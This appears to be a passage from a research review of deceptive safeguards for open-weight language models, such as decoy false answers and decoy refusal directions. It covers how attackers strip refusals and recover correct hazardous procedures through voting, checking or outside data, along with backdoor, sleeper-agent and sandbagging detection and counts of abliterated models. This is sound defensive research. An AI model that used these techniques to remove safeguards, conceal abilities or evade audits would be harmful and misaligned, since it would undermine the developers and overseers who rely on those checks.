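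In the honeypot study, HarmBench counted 58% of attacks as successful without the ranking loss, and about 58% of those successes gave usable help. With the strongest ranking loss, the success rate rose to 66%, but the usable share of successes fell to 43%. Multiplying the figures suggests that usable answers fell from about 34% of all attempts to 29%, so a developer who looked only at attack success would have rejected the model that gave less usable help.

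This also limits what the earlier comparisons of defenses can show. The judge that Hossain and colleagues used gave credit for convincing answers, so a model that gave convincing falsehoods would have scored no better than one with no defense.

Measuring correctness is harder because someone has to know the right answer. The expert audit shows how much the result can change when an expert checks an automated judge. A fatal flaw is also a narrow criterion. It means that a procedure fails as written, but a failed procedure can still be dangerous, and an answer in which the judge found no fatal flaw may still be partly wrong. The fatal-flaw rate also describes single answers, whereas an attacker with a downloaded model can ask the same question repeatedly and combine the replies.

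## Experiment: what attackers can detect and recover

Attackers can question a model repeatedly to try to get past its false answers, but how far this gets them depends largely on what else they know. Russinovich tested Fool's Gold against attackers who had only the model, those who could also check whether a given value was right, and those who had another source of correct values. Attackers who can only check values are worse off than those with another source, because the model may never produce the right value for them to check.

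### Attackers with only the model

An attacker's simplest approach is to collect a few answers and pick the best. In one test, attackers had four answers to each request from the defended Qwen3-14B, the model with the highest fatal-flaw rate. Choosing the answer that agreed most with the others worked no better than choosing at random. Whatever method they used to choose, including asking a strong model for help, attackers found an answer without a fatal flaw on at most 18% of requests. Someone who already knew which answers were sound would have found one on only 16% to 27% of requests, compared with 78% to 98% for undefended models. Help from a strong model was more useful against an earlier defended version of Qwen3.5-122B, where attackers who had it recovered roughly half as much as they did without the defense.

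Comparing many answers and taking the most common value for each detail works better. Suppose an attacked model gives the correct oven temperature for bread, 230°C, in 35% of its answers, and the other 65% divide evenly among six wrong temperatures. Out of 64 answers, about 22 give 230°C and about 7 give each wrong temperature, so the attacker picks the right value even though most answers are wrong. But if the model gives 150°C in 45% of its answers, about 29 of the 64 give that temperature, and the attacker picks it instead. Collecting more answers then only makes the attacker more confident in the wrong temperature.

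Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measures this difference as the chance that two wrong answers agree:

*C* = Σ *n*ₐ(*n*ₐ − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)]

Here *n* is the number of wrong answers and *n*ₐ is the number that give one particular wrong value, *a*. With many answers, *C* is about 17% when six wrong temperatures are equally common. It rises to about 50% when 150°C takes 45% of all answers and four other wrong temperatures take 5% each. In Althoubi's study of ordinary mistakes, *C* was higher with a model's reasoning mode on than off in all ten comparisons. On one mathematics test it rose from 38% to 51%. Reasoning might also make planted errors more consistent, but the study did not include any.

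Voting can mislead even when nobody has planted an error. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, had two small models answer 198 graduate-level science questions about 64 times each. Voting was less likely to be right than a single answer on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other. Average accuracy still rose slightly, because voting helped a great deal on some of the other questions.

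Russinovich hoped to exploit this weakness with decoys that repeat one false value. The table shows how well this worked on 24 requests per model. The last column gives the results for a cautious attacker who accepts a procedure only when the vote is clear.

| Defended model, after attack | Fatal-flaw rate of single answers (%) | Complete procedures recovered from 64 answers (%) | Procedures the cautious attacker accepted |
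|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 89.9 | 8.3 | 1 right, 0 wrong |
| gemma-4-31B | 85.7 | 25.0 | 3 right, 2 wrong |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 50.8 | 62.5 | 13 right, 0 wrong |

The defense worked best on Qwen3-14B, where voting recovered 2 of the 24 procedures. In a related comparison, voting recovered 18 of 24 from the undefended version. When Russinovich extended the test to 74 requests, the cautious attacker accepted 15 procedures, 10 of which contained a false critical detail. Without the defense, 98% of the procedures the attacker accepted were correct. Russinovich compares this to honeywords, because a false value passes the same test as the true one.

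Qwen3.5-27B passed the study's main test, yet it offers little protection against an attacker who collects 64 answers. About half of its single answers were fatally flawed, but the errors were scattered enough that voting removed most of them. Every procedure the cautious attacker accepted was correct, so he would have had good reason to trust the results. The fatal-flaw rate alone is therefore not enough to predict how much an attacker can recover.

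The recovery rates are rough because the study compares each answer with a single reference procedure, so it can count a valid alternative as a failure. In one check of undefended models, about 40% of the apparent failures were coherent alternatives, so the true recovery rates may be higher. The test did not work on gpt-oss-20b, GLM-4.5-Air or Qwen3.8-27B, because voting recovered too little even from their undefended versions. It gave 37.5% for Qwen3.5-122B, but a human review found the comparison unreliable for that model.

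An attacker could also ask the model to review its own answers. When Russinovich tried this on Qwen3-14B, the model flagged true and false values alike, and following its advice made true values wrong nearly as often as it corrected false ones. Some Chinese open-weight models are much better at recognizing their own falsehoods. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studied models trained to censor political topics such as the Tiananmen protests. When asked to classify their own answers as true or false, these models did almost as well as an uncensored model. The difference may arise because Fool's Gold trains the attacked model to favor false values, and that same model does the reviewing.

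### Attackers who can check answers

Russinovich next gave the cautious attacker a perfect checker, which could test whether a value was right but could not suggest one. Requests had a median of four or five critical details. On Qwen3-14B, the attacker obtained a correct procedure for 4.2% of requests with no checking, 16.1% when he could check half the details, and 41.7% when he could check them all. The 4.2% figure is below 8.3% because this attacker rejects procedures when the vote is unclear.

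Checking cannot recover a true value that the model never gives. For 20 of 100 sampled critical details, none of the model's 64 answers contained the right value. An attacker who checks only some details may also accept a procedure that is wrong in one he didn't check. This happened on at most 3.4% of requests. When he could check only a quarter of the details, 80% of the procedures he accepted were right.

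These figures assume that checking takes no time or money. Real checks might require an expert or an experiment, and the study did not measure how much time or money they would take, which is central to the case for Fool's Gold. An attacker can recover a complete procedure for about two-fifths of requests even from the best-defended model if checking is quick and cheap, but he may give up long before that if each check takes weeks.

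### Attackers with an outside source

An outside source can supply the values that the model never gives. Russinovich tested this by training the attacked Qwen3-14B further, either on harmless answers or on another model's answers to hazardous requests. The other model's refusals had already been removed, and nobody checked its answers before they were used for training.

| Qwen3-14B, after attack | Fatal-flaw rate (%) | Critical details stated correctly (%) |
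|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 20 | 52 |
| Defended | 83 | 16 |
| Defended, then trained on harmless answers | 60 | 16 |
| Defended, then trained ten times as long on harmless answers | 42 | 16 |
| Defended, then trained on outside answers | 30 | 38 |
| Defended, then trained on deliberately false outside answers | 87 | 15 |

Training on harmless answers halved the fatal-flaw rate without restoring any correct content. The model replaced many false details with vague wording or left them out. A bread recipe that says to bake the loaf "in a hot oven until done" contains no fatal error, but it doesn't tell the reader what temperature to use. After the longer training, voting recovered 5 of 24 procedures, the same 5 that it recovered from an undefended model with identical training. The training also reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary laboratory protocols from 41.0% to 35.9%. The fatal-flaw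 rate was still falling when training ended, so the effect of training for longer is unknown.

General training helped more with the censored models. Casademunt and colleagues trained one on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored topics, and the share of known facts they could recover from ten answers rose from 26% to 73%. No technique they tested removed every falsehood. The censored models occasionally told the truth before any intervention, and their developers had probably not trained them to keep giving false answers after someone modified them.

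Rewarding the defended Qwen3-14B for compliance also failed to restore correct answers. After two versions of this training, 62.5% and 53.0% of its answers to unfamiliar requests were fatally flawed, compared with 7% to 8% for undefended models after the same training. The reward did not depend on whether an answer was correct, so a convincing false answer could score as well as a true one. Adding a reward for agreement between answers reduced the rate to 32%, still about three times the undefended rate. However, the agreement reward stayed very small throughout, so this result is little guide to what a better version could do.

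Training on outside answers raised the defended model's share of correct details from 16% to 38%. An undefended model with the same training also got 38% of details correct, so the improvement came mainly from the answers' content. When Russinovich used false versions of the same answers, the defended model did not improve, and the undefended one fell from 53% of details correct to 16%.

An attacker can therefore weaken the defense without checking each outside answer, as long as the source is mostly right. But the repaired model still gave a fully usable answer only 6.8% of the time, compared with 15.4% for the attacked model without the defense. If the outside source is another capable model, the attacker may get better results by using that model directly.

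### Probes and filters

An attacker may be able to recognize a false answer without knowing the true one. A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. Researchers often evaluate probes by AUROC, which here is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen flawed answer than to a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

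On the attacked Qwen3-14B, a probe that Russinovich trained on answers labeled as flawed or sound scored 0.969. Probes trained without labels scored 0.89 to 0.92 with a well-chosen design, but only 0.57 to 0.67 when the design was chosen blindly. A text-only classifier trained with many labels reached 0.927. The errors the defense introduces are much easier to detect than flaws in the undefended model's answers, for which scores were no higher than 0.66.

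The classifiers may score highly without detecting falsehood itself. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) gives an example from another task, detecting hidden instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Simple statistics about the conversation scored between 0.91 and 0.98 in the standard test, and probes trained in the usual way flagged most harmless look-alikes. Russinovich's results also vary with the test. In a separate audit of 6,272 answers, a text classifier tested on unfamiliar requests scored only 0.557.

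Filtering with a probe kept only 12.5% of the answers. This loss is partly unavoidable, because only about 10% of Qwen3-14B's answers in the main test had no fatal flaw. Repeating a request until an answer passed the filter would not reliably produce a sound one, because a probe meant to identify decoys among answers to the same request scored 0.530, barely better than guessing. The probes seem better at identifying requests that the model answers badly than at picking out a sound answer to a given request.

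Bahuguna found a similar pattern in ordinary errors. Across all the science questions, the model was somewhat more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, but its confidence did not help to pick the right answer to a single question. Consistent errors are especially hard to detect from disagreement between answers. Althoubi cites an earlier experiment in which a detector based on disagreement scored 0.88 on errors that varied between answers but 0.46, worse than guessing, on errors that the model repeated every time.

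A good AUROC also may not improve the attacker's final choice. A filter can remove bad answers but can't supply a true value that the model never gave. Althoubi tried 280 combinations of model, test and confidence-weighted voting method, and none reliably beat a simple majority vote. When Russinovich combined probes with voting on Qwen3-14B, the attacker recovered complete procedures for at most 13.6% of requests, and more than half of the procedures the attacker accepted were still wrong.

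### Finding planted behavior

Fool's Gold is a planted conditional behavior, which stays dormant until a trigger activates it. Most research on such behavior concerns malicious versions, known as backdoors, and language models that contain them, known as sleeper agents. The trigger is usually a phrase in the prompt, though it can also be the act of fine-tuning the model (*You Are the Trigger*, 2026). An attacker activates Fool's Gold by removing refusal, so he doesn't need to search for the trigger, but he may want to know whether a model contains the defense before relying on the model.

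Probes have done very well on sleeper agents that researchers built for testing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which simple probes detected the hidden behavior even though they were built from data containing neither the trigger nor the behavior. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports an AUROC above 0.99 for these probes, and notes that finding a trigger is a different problem from detecting the moment a model starts to misbehave.

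Triggers are easiest to reconstruct when they are fixed phrases. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that relies on sleeper agents' tendency to memorize the examples used to plant their behavior. It detected 36 of 41 models that produced a fixed sentence on cue and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found working triggers in five of six models that wrote insecure code. Triggers defined by meaning, such as the year being 2028, are harder to reconstruct, and Qin, Hua and colleagues could do so in toy models but not in more realistic ones. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead trains the affected model to state its own trigger. None of these methods looks for a trigger that consists of an edit to the weights.

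*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) tests a method that makes fewer assumptions and may be more relevant to decoys. The method trains a clean public model to imitate a suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts, then searches for other prompts on which the two still differ. The signal was clear for all eight models with backdoors, for one that hid its abilities and for one that cheated on coding tests, but weaker for political censorship. All the models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and some test prompts were deliberately close to the triggers.

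Hiding from this method was difficult. When Haselhorst and colleagues trained one backdoor to avoid detection, it activated on only 13% to 48% of the prompts that should have triggered it, down from 100%. The clean model also doesn't have to be an exact twin of the suspect, so withholding the undefended original, as Fool's Gold requires, might not stop someone from detecting the defense by comparing an attacked copy with a similar public model. Nobody appears to have tried this. Even if it worked, it would reveal which topics the model handles unusually, but not the correct values.

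Removing a signal found inside a model may not change the model's behavior. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied harmless triggers that made models continue English text in French or German. Some internal features distinguished prompts with triggers from those without almost perfectly but did not control the switch in language. Russinovich tried to remove internal signals associated with false answers, and the best attempt did only about nine percentage points better than removing random signals.

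Hidden abilities can instead be hard to detect but easy to restore. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which performed poorly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team had to identify which models were concealing ability. It classified one of the five correctly at first, and two after it was allowed to train the models. Yet training on a single correct answer to a test question restored full performance in both concealing models. The same training sometimes improved models that weren't concealing ability, so an improvement did not prove concealment.

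### Disclosure and untested attackers

Russinovich assumes that attackers know how Fool's Gold works. He published the training and evaluation code. He also says any release would need a notice warning users that modified copies may confidently give false answers, so a developer could not keep the defense secret.

An attacker who is told about the decoys knows to compare answers, check details or look for another source. How much this helps depends on the model. On Qwen3.5-27B, comparing answers recovers most procedures, so disclosure would help him a great deal. On Qwen3-14B, he would know that most answers are wrong but often could not tell which details to change. Disclosure would then resemble the general warning in the Tularosa study. It might also lead an attacker to choose a different model.

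Several kinds of attacker remain untested, including one who combines votes from different models. Research on ordinary errors suggests that voting can be less accurate than using the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was 84.3% accurate, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) found that a second model could improve a weaker one's answers, but did not establish any advantage over using the more accurate model alone. Voting may expose planted errors more easily than ordinary ones, because there is no particular reason to expect another developer's model to share them.

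Russinovich also did not test attackers who check each detail against outside documents or with a second open-weight model. Whether asking about one detail at a time helps attackers is also unknown, because even the undefended model did too poorly in that format for the test to be informative. Fine-tuning before removing refusal, instead of afterward, is untested, as are the adaptive fine-tuning attacks that have defeated earlier defenses. No one has asked people to judge, without knowing which answers are false, whether the false ones look as plausible as the real ones.

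The study excludes attackers who already have verified answers to hazardous requests, because they have what the defense is meant to withhold. This is reasonable for attackers who have all the answers they want, but less so for those who have only a few and hope to use them to recover the rest. In the auditing game, one correct answer restored performance on a whole test. Fool's Gold might resist this better, because the models in that game had an ability locked behind a password and were not trained to give stable false answers under attack. Until someone tests this, a developer cannot assume that the defense would survive an attacker with a few correct answers.

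## Observation: released models, modified copies and risk frameworks

Some people edit open-weight models, some repackage the results, and many more download a copy that someone else has already modified. The experiments on these models, however, mostly assume a single attacker who downloads a model, removes its safeguards and then asks it for harmful help. The two main deception experiments also assume that the developer has kept every undefended version private, which is often untrue of the models people use today.

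### Counting modified copies

The largest audit, Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), searched Hugging Face for models whose names, tags or descriptions contained words such as "uncensored". By 9 September 2025 there were 8,608 such repositories from 1,303 accounts, with 43.1 million recorded downloads. They made up less than 1% of the more than two million models on the site. Alibaba's unmodified Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct alone had 38.4 million downloads.

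These figures do not measure how many people use modified models. One person may download the same model several times, and Hugging Face gave no download figure for about a tenth of the repositories. One of the search terms, "roleplay", can also match models that still refuse harmful requests. The keyword search also misses modified models with ordinary names. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), which examines the use of modified models in cybercrime, describes finding them on a large scale as the biggest barrier to studying them.

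A newer count covers only abliteration, the common method of editing out a refusal direction. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. This total is not comparable with Sokhansanj's, which also counts models modified by other methods.

Examining the models themselves could give a more reliable count. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (2026) describes a test that combines two signs of tampering, one in a model's activations and one in its weights. The test achieved an AUROC of 0.95 on 273 checkpoints, which included harmless fine-tuned models as well as abliterated ones. On model families not used to calibrate it, its average accuracy across modified and unmodified models was 89%. Hosting sites could use a test like this to label modified copies,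 although each sign has known blind spots.

Modified versions also appear within days of major releases, according to both this paper and Russinovich, so a defense that delayed safety removal by even a few weeks would change the current situation.

### People who remove safeguards and people who download copies

The top five accounts in Sokhansanj's audit served 60.6% of downloads and the top 20 served 85.8%, leaving 14.2% for the other 1,283 accounts. Several of the largest accounts seem to belong to individuals who convert and host models in bulk. They may be passing on other people's edits, so these figures do not mean that 20 people removed most of the safeguards.

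Much of this work makes the models easier to run at home. More than half of the repositories contained files in a format designed for consumer hardware. The most common size was about 8 billion parameters, which fits on a mid-range graphics card. Many repositories also stored the weights at lower precision to save memory, so a decoy has to still work after that rounding as well as after the attack.

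*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) divides potential attackers into four groups. Ordinary users do not change the weights and rely on tools and tricks that others have published. Skilled developers can fine-tune or edit a model on a single machine. Professional teams can do full fine-tuning, and the best-resourced actors have data and computing power comparable to the original developer's. Once someone in a more capable group publishes a modified copy, ordinary users can run it.

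This affects the two kinds of deception differently. A decoy that protects refusal has to defeat the most capable person who is willing to share the result, because one shared copy is enough for everyone else. False answers, however, stay in the copy and reach everyone who downloads it, and those people are less able to detect them. Russinovich notes that filtering answers by their activations requires special access to the running model, which users of a re-shared copy do not have. But someone could repair the model before sharing it, for example by training it on another model's answers, and every downloader would benefit.

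Whether the person sharing a copy would notice the false answers depends on how they test it. Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models and 5 unmodified ones on 50 unsafe requests. The modified models complied with 80.0% on average and the unmodified ones with 19.2%, but the test did not measure whether the answers were correct. A model defended with Fool's Gold would probably comply with most requests on such a test after an attack, so someone could share it, including with people who had no harmful purpose, without realizing that many of its answers were false.

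The boundary between the groups is also shifting. WYSU reports that automated tools now let a person with a $400 laptop remove a model's safeguards in as little as a few minutes. It also cites research by NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium supported by the US government, which found that abliterated models outnumber those modified by other methods on Hugging Face. This finding supports Muhamed and colleagues' decision to design DDO against ready-made editing tools. But some of the most compliant models in Sokhansanj's test combined editing with further fine-tuning, which DDO is not designed to stop. If downloaders prefer the most compliant copies, a removal method's effectiveness may matter more than how often it is used.

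Sokhansanj's audit also contains a hint that difficulty deters modification. Microsoft's Phi models fell from 3.5% of modified repositories before March 2025 to 1.4% afterward, although Microsoft continued to release new versions. Sokhansanj suggests Phi's safeguards may be harder to remove, but did not test this, and people may have preferred other models. Alibaba's Qwen models rose from 16.6% to 32.1% over the same period, which Sokhansanj attributes partly to their wider use and good documentation.

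There is much less evidence about what people do with modified models, because the models run on private computers. WYSU describes X accounts that said they had used modified models to make pornography, and a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with one. It also quotes experts who see legitimate uses in cybersecurity research and in simulating terrorist attacks for law enforcement. These anecdotes do not show how often users need correct answers, which largely determines how much false answers would hinder them.

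### Undefended versions and close relatives

Both DDO and Fool's Gold require that attackers have no clean twin, meaning an unprotected copy of the same model. Every model in the two main studies was already public, so the results describe a hypothetical case in which the protected version is the first one released.

A developer would have to withhold more than the exact original. Developers often publish a base model, which has been pre-trained but not yet trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Meta published both a base version and an instruction-trained version of Llama-3-8B, the model used in DDO's main tests. Older and smaller models from the same family are usually public too. Russinovich's test set included three sizes of Qwen3.5 and a later Qwen model, Qwen3.8-27B.

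The table sets out what each kind of undefended model would offer an attacker, given how the two defenses work.

| Public model | Against decoys that protect refusal | Against false answers |
|---|---|---|
| The same model before the defense | The attacker can use it instead, or compare the two to find the decoys | The attacker can use it instead |
| The base model | It has had little or no refusal training, so there may be nothing to remove | It has the same basic knowledge without the trained falsehoods, but needs more training to become a good assistant |
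| An older or smaller relative | It may have ordinary refusal, which is easier to remove | It can supply or check answers, as far as its own knowledge goes |

Other companies can also publish modified versions of a developer's model. DeepSeek trained one of Alibaba's 14-billion-parameter Qwen models on output from its own R1 model and published the result. Before any attempt to remove safeguards, this model complied with 39% of Sokhansanj's unsafe requests, while none of the other models exceeded 18%. An attacker might find such a model useful even if Alibaba had defended its own version.

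Removing hazardous material from the pre-training data avoids much of this problem. The base model never learns the material, so publishing that model does not expose what the finished model is meant to hide. A developer who adds decoys later has to keep the base model and every earlier checkpoint private, and cannot undo a leak.

Even a perfectly kept secret protects only against misuse of the capabilities that a new model adds. An attacker who can get the same harmful help from an older, undefended model has little reason to struggle with the new one. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that one company may publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. A decoy may therefore remain useful only until another developer publishes an equally capable model without one.

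### Deployment and the alternatives in use

Russinovich has released no defended checkpoint. He says that safe deployment would need stronger independent checks on the decoys and a way to trace modified copies, as well as the notice to users. Tse and colleagues report that use restrictions on original models do not reliably carry over to re-uploaded derivatives, so the notice might not reach the people who need it. Muhamed and colleagues have published the code for DDO, so a developer or hosting site could apply it to a model, with or without announcing it.

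Some developers have released models with deliberate falsehoods, such as the politically censored Chinese models that Casademunt and colleagues studied. These falsehoods serve a purpose other than protecting safeguards, and they appear in ordinary use, not only after an attack.

The main alternative, filtering the training data, may not work for every kind of harm. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can limit a harmful ability that is closely tied to a useful one, as offensive hacking is to defensive cybersecurity. Attackers and defenders both need to understand software and find its flaws, so a model can probably learn much of what hacking requires from ordinary programming material. The biological knowledge that filtering removed in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments was probably easier to separate from useful knowledge.

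False answers are a poor defense against hacking, because an attacker can often run a piece of code and see at once whether it works. They might otherwise seem a better fit for abilities that filtering cannot isolate, because Fool's Gold leaves the model's knowledge in place.

Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, instead delayed giving up control. Tse and colleagues describe the release of GLM-5.3 in a framework developed jointly by Z.AI and the safety organization Concordia AI. Selected security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, customers then gained access over the internet, and Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. A developer can monitor use and change the model only until the weights become public, so staged release mainly helps to find problems and give defenders time to prepare.

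### Deception in risk frameworks

Casper and colleagues sort technical safeguards for open-weight models into five categories: selecting training data, training models to resist tampering, testing them under tampering, releasing them in stages, and tracing modified copies. Deception is not a category of its own. DDO might fit under resistance to tampering, since it is meant to preserve refusal, but Fool's Gold fits less easily because it is designed for cases where the tampering succeeds.

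The framework by Tse and colleagues appeared in November 2026, after both papers. Its list of mitigations includes cost imposition but not decoys or moving targets. One of its aims is to make removing a safeguard take an effort closer to retraining the whole model than to a few steps of fine-tuning. It also discusses encrypting weights and tying them to particular hardware, but notes that nobody has demonstrated these methods on the largest models. It most strongly endorses filtering training data, which it describes as one of the most durable defenses currently available.

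Current forms of deception would have difficulty meeting the framework's standard of evidence. Tse and colleagues want developers to measure the most dangerous ability that a well-resourced attacker could extract from the weights, and they consider tests under adversarial fine-tuning necessary before release. They also list other tampering to test, including direct editing, lower precision, merging with other models and distillation. The main DDO experiments exclude fine-tuning, and training on another model's answers greatly weakened Fool's Gold.

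Tse and colleagues would allow full release only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for both the original model and its likely modified versions. They recommend staged or restricted access if the risk is tolerable only with extra protection, and suspending the release if the risk is unacceptable. A developer using Fool's Gold would therefore need to report both the fatal-flaw rate and how much correct information attackers, including those with outside sources, can still recover.

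Özcan and colleagues likewise recommend open release only when there is credible evidence that developers can effectively mitigate the risks. As of July 2025, they found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when that condition is met. Tse and colleagues offer a more detailed procedure but warn that existing tests can make safeguards look more durable than they are. They ask developers to report the resulting uncertainty and to repeat the affected tests whenever the training data, training methods or form of release changes materially. Adding decoys changes how a model is trained, so under this rule the developer would have to retest the defended model rather than rely on the original's results.

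## Measured and likely side effects on legitimate users

Most people who download an open-weight model do not want to remove its safeguards, but a defense built into the weights can still make the model less helpful, less accurate or harder to adapt for them. Researchers have measured many of the effects on people who run the released model unchanged. They know much less about the effects on people who use modified copies, fine-tune the model or audit it, and several of the concerns below have been argued for but not measured.

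### Refusals and general ability

Defenses that strengthen refusal can cause over-refusal, in which a model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Muhamed and colleagues tested Decoy Direction Optimization (DDO), which plants a false refusal signal, on 250 harmless prompts such as "How do I kill a process in Linux?" Another language model judged the replies, and only full answers counted.

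The original Llama-3-8B fully answered 94.8% of the prompts and the version with DDO answered 91.6%, a difference of eight prompts. Muhamed and colleagues then repaired the defended model with an edit much like the one attackers use. They estimated a direction from harmless prompts the model had wrongly refused and removed it from the weights. The repaired model fully answered 99.2% of the prompts, all but two. The repair slightly weakened protection against the automated attack tool, whose success rate rose from 18.0% to 22.3%.

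On other models, DDO without the repair sometimes reduced over-refusal. Each cell below gives the original model's figure, then the defended model's.

| Model | Harmless prompts fully answered (%) | General knowledge test (%) | Conversation test (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 94.8, 91.6 | 68.1, 66.8 | 7.89, 7.38 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 98.0, 93.6 | 71.3, 70.6 | 7.92, 7.78 |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.8, 100.0 | 76.6, 76.6 | 6.78, 7.15 |
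| Gemma-2-9B | 80.4, 83.2 | 73.4, 73.6 | 8.35, 8.43 |
| Mistral-7B | 94.0, 92.0 | 60.1, 60.1 | 7.51, 7.51 |
| GLM-4-9B | 96.8, 90.8 | 70.3, 70.3 | 7.78, 7.78 |

GLM-4-9B had the largest drop in full answers, with 15 fewer than before. The knowledge and conversation scores for GLM-4-9B and Mistral-7B did not change at all, which is a surprising coincidence for the conversation test because a language model grades it. The search for settings also prioritized protection. Where possible, it excluded settings that lowered compliance with harmless validation prompts by 20 percentage points or more, which is a loose limit. A developer could set a stricter limit, but that would probably weaken the protection.

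Defenses without decoys can also cause over-refusal. Llama-3-8B fully answered only 20.8% of the harmless prompts with LAT, a defense that simulates attacks on the model's activations during training, and 60.4% with ReFAT, but 98.4% with RepBend.

Simko and colleagues report that honeypot training, which teaches a model to rank useless harmful answers above usable ones, lowered accuracy by at most about 1.5 percentage points on tests of science, common sense, mathematics and general knowledge. They also used a test of truthfulness to check whether the useless answers had spread to harmless questions. Scores mostly rose slightly, except for the written answers of Qwen3-8B with Circuit Breakers. None of these tests measures over-refusal.

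DLR-Lock, which makes a model expensive to fine-tune, had a larger side effect on ordinary users. When Sakamoto and colleagues locked a model with 600 million parameters, its accuracy fell by an average of 2.9 percentage points across seven standard tests. The loss was smaller in models they had trained themselves and could lock using the original training text, as a real developer would.

The lock also slows a model down. With the strongest lock on an 8-billion-parameter model, processing a text of about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) took 2.35 times as long as before, and a text of about 32,000 tokens took 1.22 times as long. A weaker lock reduced these figures to 1.24 and 1.04. The measurements used a custom program to run the locked layers on one type of processor, so users with other hardware might wait longer.

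### Wrong answers to harmless questions

Fool's Gold, which trains a model to give false answers if someone removes its refusals, is supposed to leave the released model as it was, and Russinovich found that it mostly did. The eight models refused harmless requests more often, by an estimated 0.6 to 9.2 percentage points. These estimates were all within his limit of 10 points, but the true increases for two models could plausibly exceed 11. Scores on a mathematics test changed by −1 to +4 points.

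Users can see a refusal but may not notice a wrong number, so Russinovich asked seven of the models 1,200 questions about ordinary laboratory protocols, without multiple-choice options. He recorded whether each model gave the right value, gave a specific wrong one or declined to commit to one. Before any attack, the share of right answers fell by an average of 1.0 percentage point when he took each model's most likely answer, and by 1.4 points when he sampled eight answers.

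The effect on gpt-oss-20b was larger than average. Its rate of specific wrong values rose by 5.3 points when it gave its most likely answer, or about one extra error for every 19 questions, and by 4.4 points when answers were sampled. Russinovich concludes that the corruption of this model is "not fully confined to hazardous requests". Yet gpt-oss-20b also had the smallest rise in denied help, at 0.6 points, so a developer who checked only for over-refusal would have ranked it the least affected of the eight models. The study's pass criteria did not include the laboratory questions.

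Other models had smaller losses, which varied with the method of collecting answers. Qwen3-14B's share of right answers fell by 4.2 points in the first test but only 1.9 in the second, where it tended to decline more often instead of stating wrong values. GLM-4.5-Air was unaffected in the first test, but in the second its share of right answers fell by 3.0 points and its share of wrong ones rose by 2.9. The two smaller Qwen3.5 models did not change, but the defense had failed on one of them, the 9-billion-parameter model.

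Russinovich also reports a small rise in fatally flawed fabrications on harmless requests, 4 percentage points overall and up to 10. Casual chatbot users might not notice an increase of this size, but it would be a reason for a laboratory that relies on the model for quantities and temperatures to choose another model.

### People who use modified copies

Someone with no interest in dangerous subjects may download a modified copy for help with fiction, or because the original refused too many innocent questions. If that copy comes from a model defended with Fool's Gold, it can give them confident falsehoods that they have no reason to expect.

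On plainly harmless science, the measured effect is modest for most models. After an attack, the seven models' accuracy on the laboratory questions fell by an average of 2.9 percentage points. gpt-oss-20b was again the exception, as its accuracy fell by 9.8 points and its rate of specific wrong answers rose by 6.2 points. Qwen3.5-122B showed the same pattern more weakly.

The falsehoods spread much further into other subjects that models normally refuse. Russinovich looked at categories of harmful request unrelated to the chemical and biological training material, and compared answers that seemed equally good. Fatal flaws were between 1.2 and 11 times as common in the defended models, an increase of 7 to 56 percentage points. People with legitimate reasons to ask about these subjects, such as security researchers who study attacks to prevent them, would be misled along with the attackers.

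Nobody has measured how decoys affect answers to questions that the original model refused only sometimes. The decoys cover only requests that it refused every time, so the training doesn't directly address these questions. For example, a chemistry teacher might use a modified copy because the original sometimes refuses questions about household chemicals. Nobody knows whether that teacher would get true or false answers.

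Some false answers may be more dangerous than the ordinary mistakes of an undefended model. In an audit of 448 answers, reviewers flagged 6.9% of those from defended models as potentially increasing a hazard, compared with 1.3% of the naturally flawed answers from undefended models. A separate check flagged 8.8% of the 1,408 decoys written for training, and the rates for individual models ranged from 5.8% to 11.9%.

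These cases arise because the main measure of success is only whether a procedure fails. In a bread recipe, a decoy that kills the yeast produces a harmless flat loaf, while one that changes the baking time from 40 minutes to four hours ruins the bread and may set the kitchen on fire. Both count as fatally flawed. The rules for writing decoys even allowed the writer to falsify a "critical safety property", and real hazardous procedures leave more room for accidents than baking does. An accident could also injure neighbors or emergency workers who never used the model.

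The audit does not settle whether the defense increases harm overall. It compares defended answers only with undefended ones that had already failed, leaving out the danger from undefended answers that work. A developer might reasonably accept a few more accidents in exchange for many fewer successful attacks, but would need estimates of both. Russinovich says the study does not establish that falsification can be made safe. He screened out flagged answers during training only for Qwen3.5-122B. He assessed most of the other models after training and did not apply the screen to Qwen3.8-27B.

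### Developers who fine-tune

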